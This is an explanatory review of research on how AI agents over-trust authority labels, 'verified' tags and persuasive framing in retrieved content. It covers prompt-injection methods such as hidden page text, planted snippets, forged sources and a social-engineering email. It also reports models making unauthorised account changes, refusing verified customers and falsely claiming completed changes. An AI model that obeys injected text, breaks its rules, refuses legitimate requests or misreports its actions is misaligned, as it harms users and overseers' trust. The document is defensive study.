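# Susceptibility of language model agents to authority cues and persuasive framing in sources

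## What does it mean for an AI agent to be swayed by how a source presents itself?

A language model agent is an AI system that searches the web, opens documents or queries a database, and then uses what it finds to answer a question or take an action. Much of what it reads carries signs of reliability, such as an official seal, a professor's name, a confident tone or the word "verified". Some sources display these signs without having earned them, and researchers want to know whether agents give the signs too much weight, even on pages that contain no hidden commands.

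*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked when a museum closes. The agent has the correct time from its training, say 6 p.m., but runs a web search anyway. The search returns a page that gives 5 p.m. with the word "verified" beside it, and the agent drops its own answer and tells the user 5 p.m. The search tool worked correctly, but using it introduced an error, even though developers add search to make answers more accurate.

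That page's claim that the museum closes at five could have moved the agent, or the "verified" label attached to the claim could have. To find out which did, a researcher can show the agent the same page without the label. If the agent now stays with 6 p.m., the label changed its answer, since the claim and the evidence for it are the same in both versions. A source's presentation sways an agent when changing the presentation alone changes the agent's answer. Whether the change was also a mistake depends on how often pages with that label are right.

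Words such as "know", "trust" and "believe" are shorthand here for what an agent does with a claim. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, take a similar approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems hold justified beliefs, but the researchers argue that what matters for safety is how the systems affect people and other agents.

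### How a web page reaches the model

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic system as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and room to reason over many steps. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that search agents run. At each step, the model either sends search queries or stops and writes its answer. A query returns a ranked list of results, each with a web address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and, where the software can extract it, the text of the page. A deep research agent repeats this loop many times, then writes a long report.

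OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When the model calls a tool, the software appends the reply as a new message with the tool role and runs the model again. Retrieved content is text that enters the conversation this way, from a search, a document store or a tool, rather than from the user or the developer. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), a paper on agent security, counts databases, document repositories and programming interfaces among the providers of retrieved content, and treats all of them as untrustworthy because they operate outside the user's direct control.

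So the museum agent sees a line of text in a message marked "tool". The mark shows which part of the software delivered the message, but not who wrote the page or whether anyone checked the time. The agent can judge the source's reliability only from more text, such as the address, the title, the wording or other pages, and the person who wants a particular answer may control much of it. For example, a snippet can come from a description that the page's owner supplies, so it can contain a claim that appears nowhere in the body of the page. Chen and colleagues include this trick among their simulated attacks.

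A web page can have more than one author. A museum's site might give official hours at the top and, further down, a visitor's comment that the museum now closes at five. *PIPES* (2026), a security paper, describes an agent choosing between restaurants rated 4.5 and 3.9. The agent would choose the first, but planted text claims that the second is rated 4.9. If the agent believes that text, it reasons sensibly from a false premise and picks the wrong restaurant.

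Sometimes the agent itself wrote the source. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, imagines an agent that concludes, without checking, that a customer is on a company's enterprise plan, and saves the conclusion to its memory store. Four days later, in a new session, the agent looks up the customer and gets the note back as a tool result, with a record identifier and timestamp. The guess now looks like a fact from a customer record, though nobody has learned anything new about the customer.

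### When the page and the training disagree

A language model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, store enough information for it to answer many questions without looking anything up. A knowledge conflict is a clash between a retrieved claim and what the model learned in training, or between two retrieved claims. The museum case is a conflict between a page and training, and a second search result that gave 6 p.m. would add a conflict between pages. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the usual taxonomy, which also includes conflicts within the model's own knowledge, where it answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

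That last possibility makes it harder to say whether the agent "knew" the closing time. A model that answers 6 p.m. once may give a different answer the next time. Sun and colleagues therefore ask the model each question twice without any documents, first as an open question and then as multiple choice. In their controlled tests, they keep only the questions on which the two answers agree. By that standard, the museum agent knew the closing time if it answered 6 p.m. in both formats.

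A conflict does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a prevalent cause, and opening hours can easily change after a model's training has ended. The museum may have switched to winter hours, the page may be three years old, or its author may have misread a sign. The model cannot tell which time is right from "six" in its parameters and "five" on the page alone, so it needs another basis for choosing, and the word "verified" is readily available.

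The agent's purpose in searching also matters. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) distinguishes between finding an answer by following the evidence and starting from a plausible answer and searching to confirm it. The museum agent was trying to confirm an answer, and the user would have had the right time if it had skipped the search.

### Obeying, agreeing and believing

An agent can arrive at a wrong closing time in several ways that look alike from the outside.

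One is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions that someone places in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. For example, the museum's page might contain a hidden line telling AI assistants to report that the museum is closed today and to send visitors to a rival attraction, and the agent fails if it obeys.

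Sycophancy is agreeing with something because the user said it. For example, the user writes, "I'm fairly sure it closes at five," and the agent, which would otherwise have answered six, agrees. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes a cue from the user the first condition for sycophancy, meaning that the user must have expressed a belief, preference or assumption, openly or by implication. A model can be sycophantic even when the user is right, because the test is whether agreement has displaced the model's independent judgement.

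In the original example, the agent believed the page because of its label. The user had expressed no opinion, and the page contained no instructions. Accepting a claim because of its supposed source is called source deference. Kumar and Chopra distinguish it from sycophancy using two notes that support the same wrong answer. One attributes the answer to "the verified source". In the other, the user claims to be a domain expert and to be pretty sure of the answer. Since both notes give the same answer, any difference in the model's response has to come from who vouches for it and how.

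The difference between obeying a source and believing it matters in practice because developers have put a lot of work into stopping agents from obeying. Under the *Model Spec*, tool outputs have no authority by default, and a model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Suppose the museum's page contains both the line about the rival attraction and the line "Verified closing time: 5 p.m." An agent that follows the rule perfectly will disregard the order to redirect visitors. But the rule doesn't help it judge whether the closing time is true, because that line is already information, and of the kind the agent was looking for.

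Kumar and Chopra argue that an agent has to decide both which instructions to follow and which factual claims to accept, and that training it to do the first does not by itself teach it to do the second. An agent could ignore a document's request to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task. Chen and colleagues use both routes to attack search agents. They hide text in a web page's code, written in one version as commands to the agent and in another as third-person statements that pass for evidence, without changing what a human visitor sees.

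Filters run into the same difficulty. A program that scans incoming text for suspicious commands can flag "ignore your instructions", but it has no reason to flag a false "closes at 5 p.m.", which would be an ordinary sentence if the museum did close at five. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem even with injection attacks. It says the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, in which people are manipulated with plausible stories, and that catching them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. One attack email that OpenAI reproduces reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring and states that the assistant has "full authorization" to process employee records through approved channels. The email does contain commands, but they rely on a false claim about who approved them.

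Source deference can lead to a wrong answer even without an attacker. If a museum employee posted the winter hours in November, marked them as checked, and forgot to update the page in spring, the agent would give the same wrong answer.

### Who is speaking, how the text is written, what feeling it appeals to

The signs that make a page convincing are of several kinds, and they do not deserve equal credit.

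An authority cue is a sign that a claim comes from an expert, an institution or a verified source. On the museum's page it could be the institution's name in the web address, a signature from the head of visitor services, or the word "verified". *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests the simplest form, attributing the same suggested answer to a multiple-choice question to "a professor" in one condition and "my dog" in another. Chen and colleagues forge sources with plausible institutional addresses, invented credentials and academic formatting. They also use the number of apparent speakers as an authority cue, by staging agreement among several pages that seem to come from unrelated parties, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum.

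Persuasive framing is wording that makes a claim more convincing without adding evidence. "The museum closes at five" and "Effective closing time (all galleries): 17:00, confirmed" make much the same claim, but the second looks like a record. Framing includes confidence, technical vocabulary and tidy structure. It also includes the presentation in Bronder's scenario, where an unchecked note comes back formatted like a database entry. Framing is not always easy to distinguish from evidence. A date on the museum's notice, for example, would be real evidence, since a reader could use it to judge whether the hours are current.

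Framing can also appeal to emotion. The museum might write on its page about a family who arrived at half past five and stood in the rain with two small children, and beg readers to spare others the same. The story makes the claim more urgent and sympathetic but gives almost no reason to believe it. The *Model Spec* lists a moral appeal of this type, a warning that thousands of people will die unless the model complies, among the arguments that should not change how a model interprets its higher-level rules. A source can apply the same pressure when it states a plain fact and makes no request.

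On real pages these cues appear together, so it is hard to tell which one swayed an agent. The word "verified", for example, names a kind of source but also sounds confident and positive. Kumar and Chopra worried that their notes might be influencing agents through emotional tone, so they ran a separate test to distinguish the effects of tone and authority.

An authority cue can carry real information, which tone usually cannot. A museum sets its own hours, so an agent reasons well if it trusts the museum's website over a travel blog about them. But an agent often sees only a sign of authority, such as the word "verified", which anyone can type.

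### Why refusing to trust is no solution

An agent could avoid being misled by labels by ignoring them, or by ignoring retrieved content altogether and relying on its training. An agent that relies only on its training answers the museum question correctly until the museum changes its hours. After that it is wrong every time, even though a search would find the correct hours.

An agent cannot work out a closing time from first principles, so it has to take somebody's word for it. People are in much the same position. Marchal and colleagues start from an old observation in the theory of knowledge that nobody has the time, ability or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. Under the *Model Spec*, models should answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources, but a model that follows this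 guidance still has to work out which sources are reliable.

An agent can also be too suspicious of its sources. Chen and colleagues track "false rejection", in which a defensive agent rejects a legitimate product or service along with the fraudulent one. In the museum example, suppose the winter hours are real. An agent that has learned to discount anything marked "verified" will still report a 6 p.m. closing time, and a user who arrives at 5:30 will find the museum closed. Kumar and Chopra argue against training agents to disregard outside information, because a good source can correct a model's mistake or supply a fact it never learned.

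The agent should switch to 5 p.m. if the page is right and stay with 6 p.m. if it is wrong, without being told which is the case. To judge this, it can open the museum's own site, look for a date on the notice, or check whether a second page got its information independently of the first. If the conflict remains, it can give the user both times and explain that they disagree. Sun and colleagues stress this last step because people typically read only the final answer of a long run. A user who sees only "5 p.m." can't tell that the agent ever had another answer.

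## How can over-trust be told apart from reasonable trust?

The museum agent gave a wrong answer because it trusted a page, but that alone doesn't make the trust unreasonable, since even good sources are sometimes wrong. To call the trust excessive, a researcher needs a standard for how much a given source should change the agent's confidence in a claim, and probability theory supplies one.

The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply Bayes' theorem to arguments between people. The theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It needs three quantities: the probability of the claim beforehand, the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of seeing it anyway if the claim is false. The last two, divided, make the likelihood ratio. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the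 probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose the museum closes at either five or six, and the agent's training leads it to give 5 p.m. a probability of 0.20, which is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. It then consults a source that reports 5 p.m. and is right nine times in ten on questions with two possible answers. That source would report 5 p.m. with probability 0.90 if the museum did close at five, and with probability 0.10 if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. An agent that has to give a single answer should switch to 5 p.m., although it will be wrong in about three such cases out of ten.

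Now suppose the agent knows nothing about the source and sees only the word "verified", which appears on 90% of pages with correct hours and 60% of pages with incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, which raises the probability of 5 p.m. from 0.20 to 0.27. The agent should take the earlier time a little more seriously but still answer 6 p.m. If it switches because of the label, it has trusted the label too much, even if the page happens to be right.

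A label that appears on most true pages is weak evidence that a page is true if it also appears on most false pages, so the two examples differ even though both contain the figure 90%.

### What goes into a source's reliability

In practice an agent seldom knows that a source is right nine times in ten. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in work from 2003, treated reliability as one more thing to be uncertain about, and Hahn and colleagues use a model of the same type. The chance of hearing a report, if the claim is true, is

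P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

and a matching formula covers the case where the claim is false. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.80 chance that a page is reliable, in which case it always gives the right time, and that an unreliable page gives one of the two times at random. If the museum closes at five, the chance that the page gives 5 p.m. is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90. If the museum closes at six, the chance is 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 9 again, so this is one way for a source to be right nine times in ten.

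The model limits how far a doubtful source can raise belief. Hahn and colleagues point out that stronger and stronger evidence from a fully reliable source brings belief close to certainty, but the effect of evidence from a partly reliable source levels off. Suppose the museum page said that three members of staff had checked the closing time and photographed the door. As long as there is a 0.20 chance that the page's report is unconnected to the truth, the probability that the closing time is 5 p.m. can't rise above 0.69. Extra detail helps only if it gives the agent a reason to think the page is more reliable.

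A claim is also evidence about how reliable its source is. The agent thought 5 p.m. unlikely, so when a page reports it, the probability that the page is reliable falls from 0.80 to 0.62 in this example. If a second, independent page of the same quality also gives 5 p.m., the first page's probability of being reliable rises to 0.85. Madsen and colleagues, who compared people's judgements with Bovens and Hartmann's model, describe this fall and rise as a U-shaped path.

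The convenient assumption that unreliable sources answer at random doesn't suit every source. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises it and considers sources with a systematic bias instead. In the museum example, an unreliable page might give 5 p.m. whatever the truth, perhaps because a rival attraction wrote it. If so, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 5 and the probability of 5 p.m. reaches only 0.56. An agent therefore needs some idea of why a source might be wrong, as well as how often.

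### Copied labels and copied reports

The word "verified" is stronger evidence that a page is accurate when fewer inaccurate pages carry it. The table below starts from a 0.20 probability that a page is accurate and assumes that 90% of accurate pages carry the word. Only the share of inaccurate pages that carry it varies.

| Inaccurate pages with the label | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 5 p.m. after seeing the label |
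|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.20 |

When few inaccurate pages have the label, it is as reliable a guide as the source that is right nine times in ten. That gives the owners of inaccurate pages a reason to add it. By the last row, the label no longer helps a reader identify accurate pages, although the accurate pages themselves have not changed. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that anyone can freely vouch for a source, so a listener learns little from such claims when the speaker's goals may differ from the listener's. But a listener can judge checkable content on its merits, whoever supplies it.

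Listeners can slow this decline by checking. Dan Sperber, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If that holds for web pages, agents that accept "verified" without checking make the label more attractive to people who haven't verified anything.

Repeated reports raise a similar problem. If two sources that are each right nine times in ten independently give 5 p.m., the agent multiplies the odds by 9 twice, and the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.95. But if the second page copied the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 0.69, however many copies the agent finds. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) includes this distinction in its test scenarios, where an original observer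 makes a record and a "relay" passes it on faithfully without observing anything new. Real copies are harder to spot, because a page may not list its source. Some cases fall in between, such as an editor who telephones the museum before reprinting its hours and so adds some evidence.

### Vigilance and distrust

An agent that met this standard would have what psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Sperber, Clément and colleagues introduced the term in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) for the mental mechanisms that protect people against misinformation from others. They see it as the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust in general. They compare it to walking down a busy street, where people pass close to strangers without hesitation because everyone watches where the others are going. This usually takes so little effort that nobody notices it, but people pay closer attention when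 somebody behaves oddly.

Vigilance towards a source covers both competence and honesty. Sperber and colleagues regard honesty as the bigger problem, since other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. A listener can also be vigilant towards the message by comparing it with what they already know. For an agent, then, epistemic vigilance is the ability to judge both a speaker and a message, accepting what is sound and rejecting what is not. In the museum calculation, judging the speaker gives the 0.80 chance that the page is reliable, and judging the message gives the prior probability of 0.20. Psychology research has also combined the two traditions. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in agents, cites research in which a Bayesian model that accounts for an adviser's motives best described people's judgements.

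### Measuring how far a source moves an agent

Experimenters rarely have access to an agent's probabilities, so they usually infer its trust from changes in its answers. The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which an agent abandons its answer for the one a source suggests. To exclude questions the model would have got wrong anyway, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, count a flip only when the model chose the correct option under a neutral prompt and then moved to the wrong option that the source named. Kumar and Chopra test whether adding any note at all changes the model's answers. Their placebo, a factual note in the same format, flipped between 0.0% and 2.9% of answers.

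Even when measured carefully, a high flip rate can come from uncertainty about the questions as well as gullibility about the source, because an answer flips only when its probability crosses 0.5. In the example above, the "verified" label moves an agent from 0.20 to 0.27, which doesn't change its answer. An agent that started at 0.45 and gave the label the same weight would reach 0.55 and flip.

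Counting flips to wrong answers also doesn't show how an agent responds to good advice. *Wavering Oracles* (2026), on language models in scientific work, describes three small models that responded to suggestions very differently. SmolLM3-3B behaved as if any explicit suggestion were fully credible, right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini resisted even correct suggestions. Qwen3-4B came closer to accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. In a test with only wrong suggestions, GPT-4o-mini's resistance would look like good judgement.

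For numerical answers, researchers can measure the size of the change. Weight of advice is the share of the distance that an estimate moves towards a source:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (source's figure − first estimate)

Suppose an agent estimates that a museum has 400,000 visitors a year, reads a page that gives 600,000, and settles on 450,000. Its weight of advice is 50,000 / 200,000, or 0.25. An agent that ignores the page scores 0, and one that adopts its figure scores 1.

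*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity "trust weight" in its simulations of how models could learn from outside claims. In the main experiment, the researchers asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a figure, which was either correct or a third, half, two or three times the true value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as scored by independent raters. A discerning model should change its answer more for a more reliable site. When the researchers compared pairs of sites on the same question and with the same size of error, the more reliable site produced the larger change in 51% or 52% of cases for every model, compared with 50% by chance. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, though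 both effects were small.

The models were hardly better at telling which claims would improve their answers. In 21.3% of all trials they moved from a wrong answer towards the truth, and in 22.1% they moved from a wrong answer further away from it. Newer and larger models were better at this, with GPT-5 the best of the 13, but they paid no more attention to reliability. The study's design may somewhat exaggerate this inattention. A well-informed reader should give little credit to a figure three times too large even when a respected newspaper prints it, so the newspaper's reputation should matter less.

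Zhang and colleagues isolate reputation more cleanly with a swap test. Two sources disagree, one supporting answer A and the other answer B. In one version the first source has the better record of past accuracy, and in the other the researchers exchange the two records and leave everything else alone. The score is

swap effect = P(agent chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(agent chooses B | A's source has the better record)

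in percentage points. If nothing else favours either side, an agent that always picks the more probable answer should score 100. GPT-6 Sol did so. Kimi-K2.6 scored 88.3, Grok 4.3 scored 73.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.3. At the bottom, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.0, meaning that the exchange of records made no difference to how often it chose B. A high score for one cue doesn't guarantee attention to the others. Changing whether reports came from independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7, perhaps because GPT-6 Sol had already let the track records decide.

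The swap test shows whether a track record matters to an agent, but it can't show whether the record matters by the right amount. For that, researchers can state a source's accuracy and compare the agent's response with Bayes' theorem. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, which is at least the right direction. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* measures the amount. Its experiments estimate, from hundreds of repeated runs on four-option questions, how far a suggestion shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the suggested answer. For a source that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the shift should be

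log(3r / (1 − r))

The ideal shift is zero when r is 25%, the accuracy of pure guessing, and negative below that, because a source that does worse than guessing is evidence against whatever it suggests. When the stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the ideal shift rises by 5.89. The measured shift rose by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and by 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggestion even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at zero. These are very small models, and the researchers leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

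Somewhat larger models vary in how they treat unreliable sources. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models with a Bayesian reference that discounts an unreliable source's claim from the start and drops it once observations contradict it. Llama-3.1-8B did neither when asked to report a rate, and Gemma-3-12B discounted the claim but did not drop it. Qwen3-32B did both. It initially gave a weight of 0.82 to a rate from an unreliable source and 0.99 to one from a reliable source. After sixteen observations, these weights had fallen to 0.45 and 0.83.

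### Telling discernment from reluctance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions under uncertainty, combines the response to good claims and the response to bad ones. It assumes that each claim produces some degree of conviction in the agent, and that the agent accepts the claim when its conviction passes a threshold. True claims produce more conviction on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of true claims that the agent accepts and F the share of false ones. Then

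d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. An agent that accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means that it accepts claims readily, and a positive c means that it is reluctant.

Consider an agent that accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, its d′ is about 1.03 and its c about −0.77. After its developers add a warning about unreliable sources, it accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its d′ is now about 1.10, almost unchanged, while its c has risen to about +0.29. The developers could report that the warning cut acceptance of false claims by two-thirds, but the agent is hardly better at telling true claims from false ones. It mostly accepts fewer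 of both, which is close to blanket distrust of sources. By comparison, an agent with a d′ of 2 and no bias would accept 84% of true claims and only 16% of false ones.

Whether the warning helps depends on how many of the claims the agent reads are true. If 90 out of 100 are true, the original agent makes 15 mistakes, rejecting 9 true claims and accepting 6 false ones. With the warning it makes 38, nearly all by rejecting true claims. If only 50 are true, the warning cuts the mistakes from 35 to 30. So no single value of c is correct, because the best value depends on the agent's sources and on how much harm each kind of error does. An agent that mostly reads official museum sites should accept claims more readily than one that reads anonymous forums, though a higher d′ would help both.

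### Seven models under pressure

Basta and colleagues used these measures on seven models from four developers. The pressure came from simulated users, and the agents retrieved no documents. The results therefore directly concern only how agents respond to disagreement from users, some of whom claimed expertise or cited a book.

The researchers asked each model 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, four times each, and kept the questions on which it gave the same answer every time. They sorted these into questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, with up to 150 in each group. A simulated user then told the model that its answer was wrong and pushed another, which was a wrong answer if the model had been right and the correct answer if it had been wrong. The wording was otherwise matched, so the researchers could count concessions to a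 correct user as H and concessions to a mistaken user as F.

The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand, or named a textbook without reporting what was in it. In a control condition the user asked the model only to double-check. The study comprised about 23,000 conversations under the ordinary system prompt, with these results:

| Model | d′, plain disagreement | d′, claimed authority | d′, repetition | d′, citation | Range of c |
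|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.58 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.50 | −0.13 to 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.32 | −0.97 to −0.51 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.44 | −1.08 to −0.56 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.43 | −1.01 to −0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.45 | −1.66 to −0.47 |
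| Llama 3.3 70B | no reliable estimate | no reliable estimate | no reliable estimate | no reliable estimate | no reliable estimate |

Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling correct users from mistaken ones. When a user claimed authority, GPT-6 Luna gave way to 61% of correct users and 7% of mistaken ones, while Ministral 3B gave way to 88% of correct users and 62% of mistaken ones. The GPT-6 models' caution also led them to reject valid corrections. When a correct user simply disagreed, Luna Pro accepted the correction only 40% of the time.

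Llama conceded in 96% to 100% of conversations, whether it or the user was right, which is too close to the ceiling for a reliable d′. It would have come first on a test of willingness to accept corrections. Its answers weren't unstable in themselves, since it abandoned only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to check.

Citations did more damage than claims of expertise in most of these models. Compared with plain disagreement, they made five of the seven models more ready to concede, lowering c by between 0.23 (GPT-6 Luna) and 0.93 (DeepSeek). Some extra readiness might be reasonable if people who can name a textbook are right more often. The fall in d′ in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models is harder to excuse. DeepSeek abandoned a correct answer in 97% of conversations when the user cited a textbook that did not exist, and corrected a wrong answer in 93% when the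 textbook was real.

The cited books were real only when the user was right. A model could therefore have told good corrections from bad by recognising a famous textbook, without knowing the answer, and the experiment can't separate this from judging the answer itself. Every model had this clue available, but four were still worse at telling good corrections from bad with citations than without.

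Stronger wording made little difference. Four people rated how much pressure each statement applied, from "I work in this field" up to a claim to be a recognised authority on the subject. Only Ministral 14B conceded reliably more often as the ratings rose, and the two GPT-6 models conceded less often. When pressure built up over several turns, models were almost always most likely to give way at the first challenge. By the Bayesian standard, they were right not to respond to intensity, because stating an uncheckable claim more forcefully adds no evidence. Models that erred did so by giving the first claim too much weight.

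Two features of the design limit how far these scores apply elsewhere. First, the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder than those it gets right, and a model may change its answer more readily on hard questions whether or not it was correct, which would raise its d′. Second, web pages may influence models more than users do. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, the same false claim changed answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief.

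Basta and colleagues also tested the same models' actions by having them play a customer-support agent who may change the email address on an account only when the system reports that the customer has passed verification. Simulated users pressed for the change with claims of expertise, citations, repetition or assurances that everyone agreed with them. Five of the models never made the change without verification in 960 conversations each, and they granted at least 98% of verified requests. These five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had easily given up correct answers, so yielding on answers did not predict policy violations.

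The two smallest models did worse, in different ways. Ministral 3B changed the address without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those 58 changes came after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule, but it refused half of the customers who had passed verification and told another 20% that it had made the change when it hadn't.

The contrast between answers and actions may be partly due to what the agents could check. The support agent had a line from the system that showed whether the customer had passed, and it was told to treat that line as authoritative. The agent answering questions had only its own reasoning and the user's word. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a trusted record that settled the disputed fact. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, whose results on the swap test differed widely, both answered every question correctly with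 the record.

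## Do models follow a false claim because an authority is said to back it?

Retrieved pages often give only the name or rank of someone said to back a claim, and rarely come with a trusted record that settles a dispute. To measure how this attribution affects models, researchers keep the claim fixed and change the authority attached to it.

Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. A neutral version contained only the question. A second version began with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the right answer, and a third used the same note with the wrong answer. The table gives each model's flip rate when the note gave the wrong answer.

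The last column compares the effect of the note with that of the self-described expert user who backs the same wrong answer. It gives the rise in wrong answers after the user's claim as a share of the rise after the note.

| Model | Right without a note | Right answers overturned by the note | User's effect as a share of the note's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 46.8% | 82.9% | 75% |
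| OLMo-2-32B | 81.8% | 82.8% | similar effects |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.1% | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.0% | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.9% | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 44.7% | user had no effect |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.9% | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of right answers. OLMo-3.1, for example, answered that humans have 24 ribs without the note and 22 with it. Gemini kept almost all its right answers. Kumar and Chopra treat Gemini as a real exception because the same prompts changed answers from every other model, although they could score only 77% of Gemini's replies.

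Some of the overturned answers may have been lucky guesses. Guessing between two options gives the right answer half the time, and OLMo-3.1 did slightly worse than that, so the note may have overturned few answers based on knowledge. Luck can't explain Grok's result, because even if all its wrong answers were guesses, only about one in ten of its right answers would be lucky, and the note overturned nearly nine in ten.

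### A source against a user

Grok's rate of wrong answers rose 80 percentage points after the note but only 1 point after the user's claim. GPT-5.4's rate rose 35 points after the note and fell 3 points after the user's claim. Testing only for sycophancy would have missed the note's effect on both models.

The two cues differed in more than the speaker. The note came before the question and stated the answer flatly, while the user spoke after it and was only "pretty sure". To match the cues more closely, Kumar and Chopra gave three models the same sentence, attributed either to "a verified expert source" or to "the user". The gap between source and user shrank from 87 points to 50 in GPT-OSS, from 59 to 34 in OLMo-3.1, and from 35 to 20 in Qwen3.5. Moving the statement before the question changed these gaps by about two points at most. Wording therefore explains part of the original gap,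 but more than half of it remains. Because the user claimed no expertise, the remaining gap could reflect the expert label as much as the difference between a source and a user.

Researchers use the term "authority bias" in nearly opposite ways. Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, use it for models that favour the user over the retrieved database, while Kumar and Chopra use it for deference to sources.

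Kumar and Chopra also varied the strength of the note on the five open models. The weakest note, "One source suggests the answer might be X", overturned the fewest answers in every model, and the "verified source" overturned the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the weakest note, 21% after "It is strongly suggested", and 66% or 67% when the note mentioned a verified source. The notes differ in certainty as well as authority, since the weakest one contains the word "might". But "strongly suggested" is also fairly confident wording, and it led Gemma-4 to the wrong answer much less often than "verified" did.

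For agents, it matters where the endorsement appears. When Kumar and Chopra moved it into a block marked as a retrieved document, the share of wrong answers fell from 85% to 41% in Qwen3.5, from 98% to 70% in GPT-OSS, from 89% to 57% in OLMo-2 and from 83% to 64% in OLMo-3.1. The rates in the first table therefore probably overstate how much a "verified" label on a web page would affect these models, but the effect in documents is still large.

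### From first-year student to physician

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether models respond to an authority's rank. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, with one added line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular option was correct. Each subject had four ranks, and each rank endorsed the right option in one version and a wrong option in another.

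The researchers present DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions as the clearest case. It got 54% right with no endorsement.

| Who endorses an option | Accuracy when the endorser is right | Accuracy when the endorser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 42% | 52% |
| Third-year medical student | 49% | 51% |
| Chief medical resident | 66% | 45% |
| Board-certified physician | 92% | 19% |

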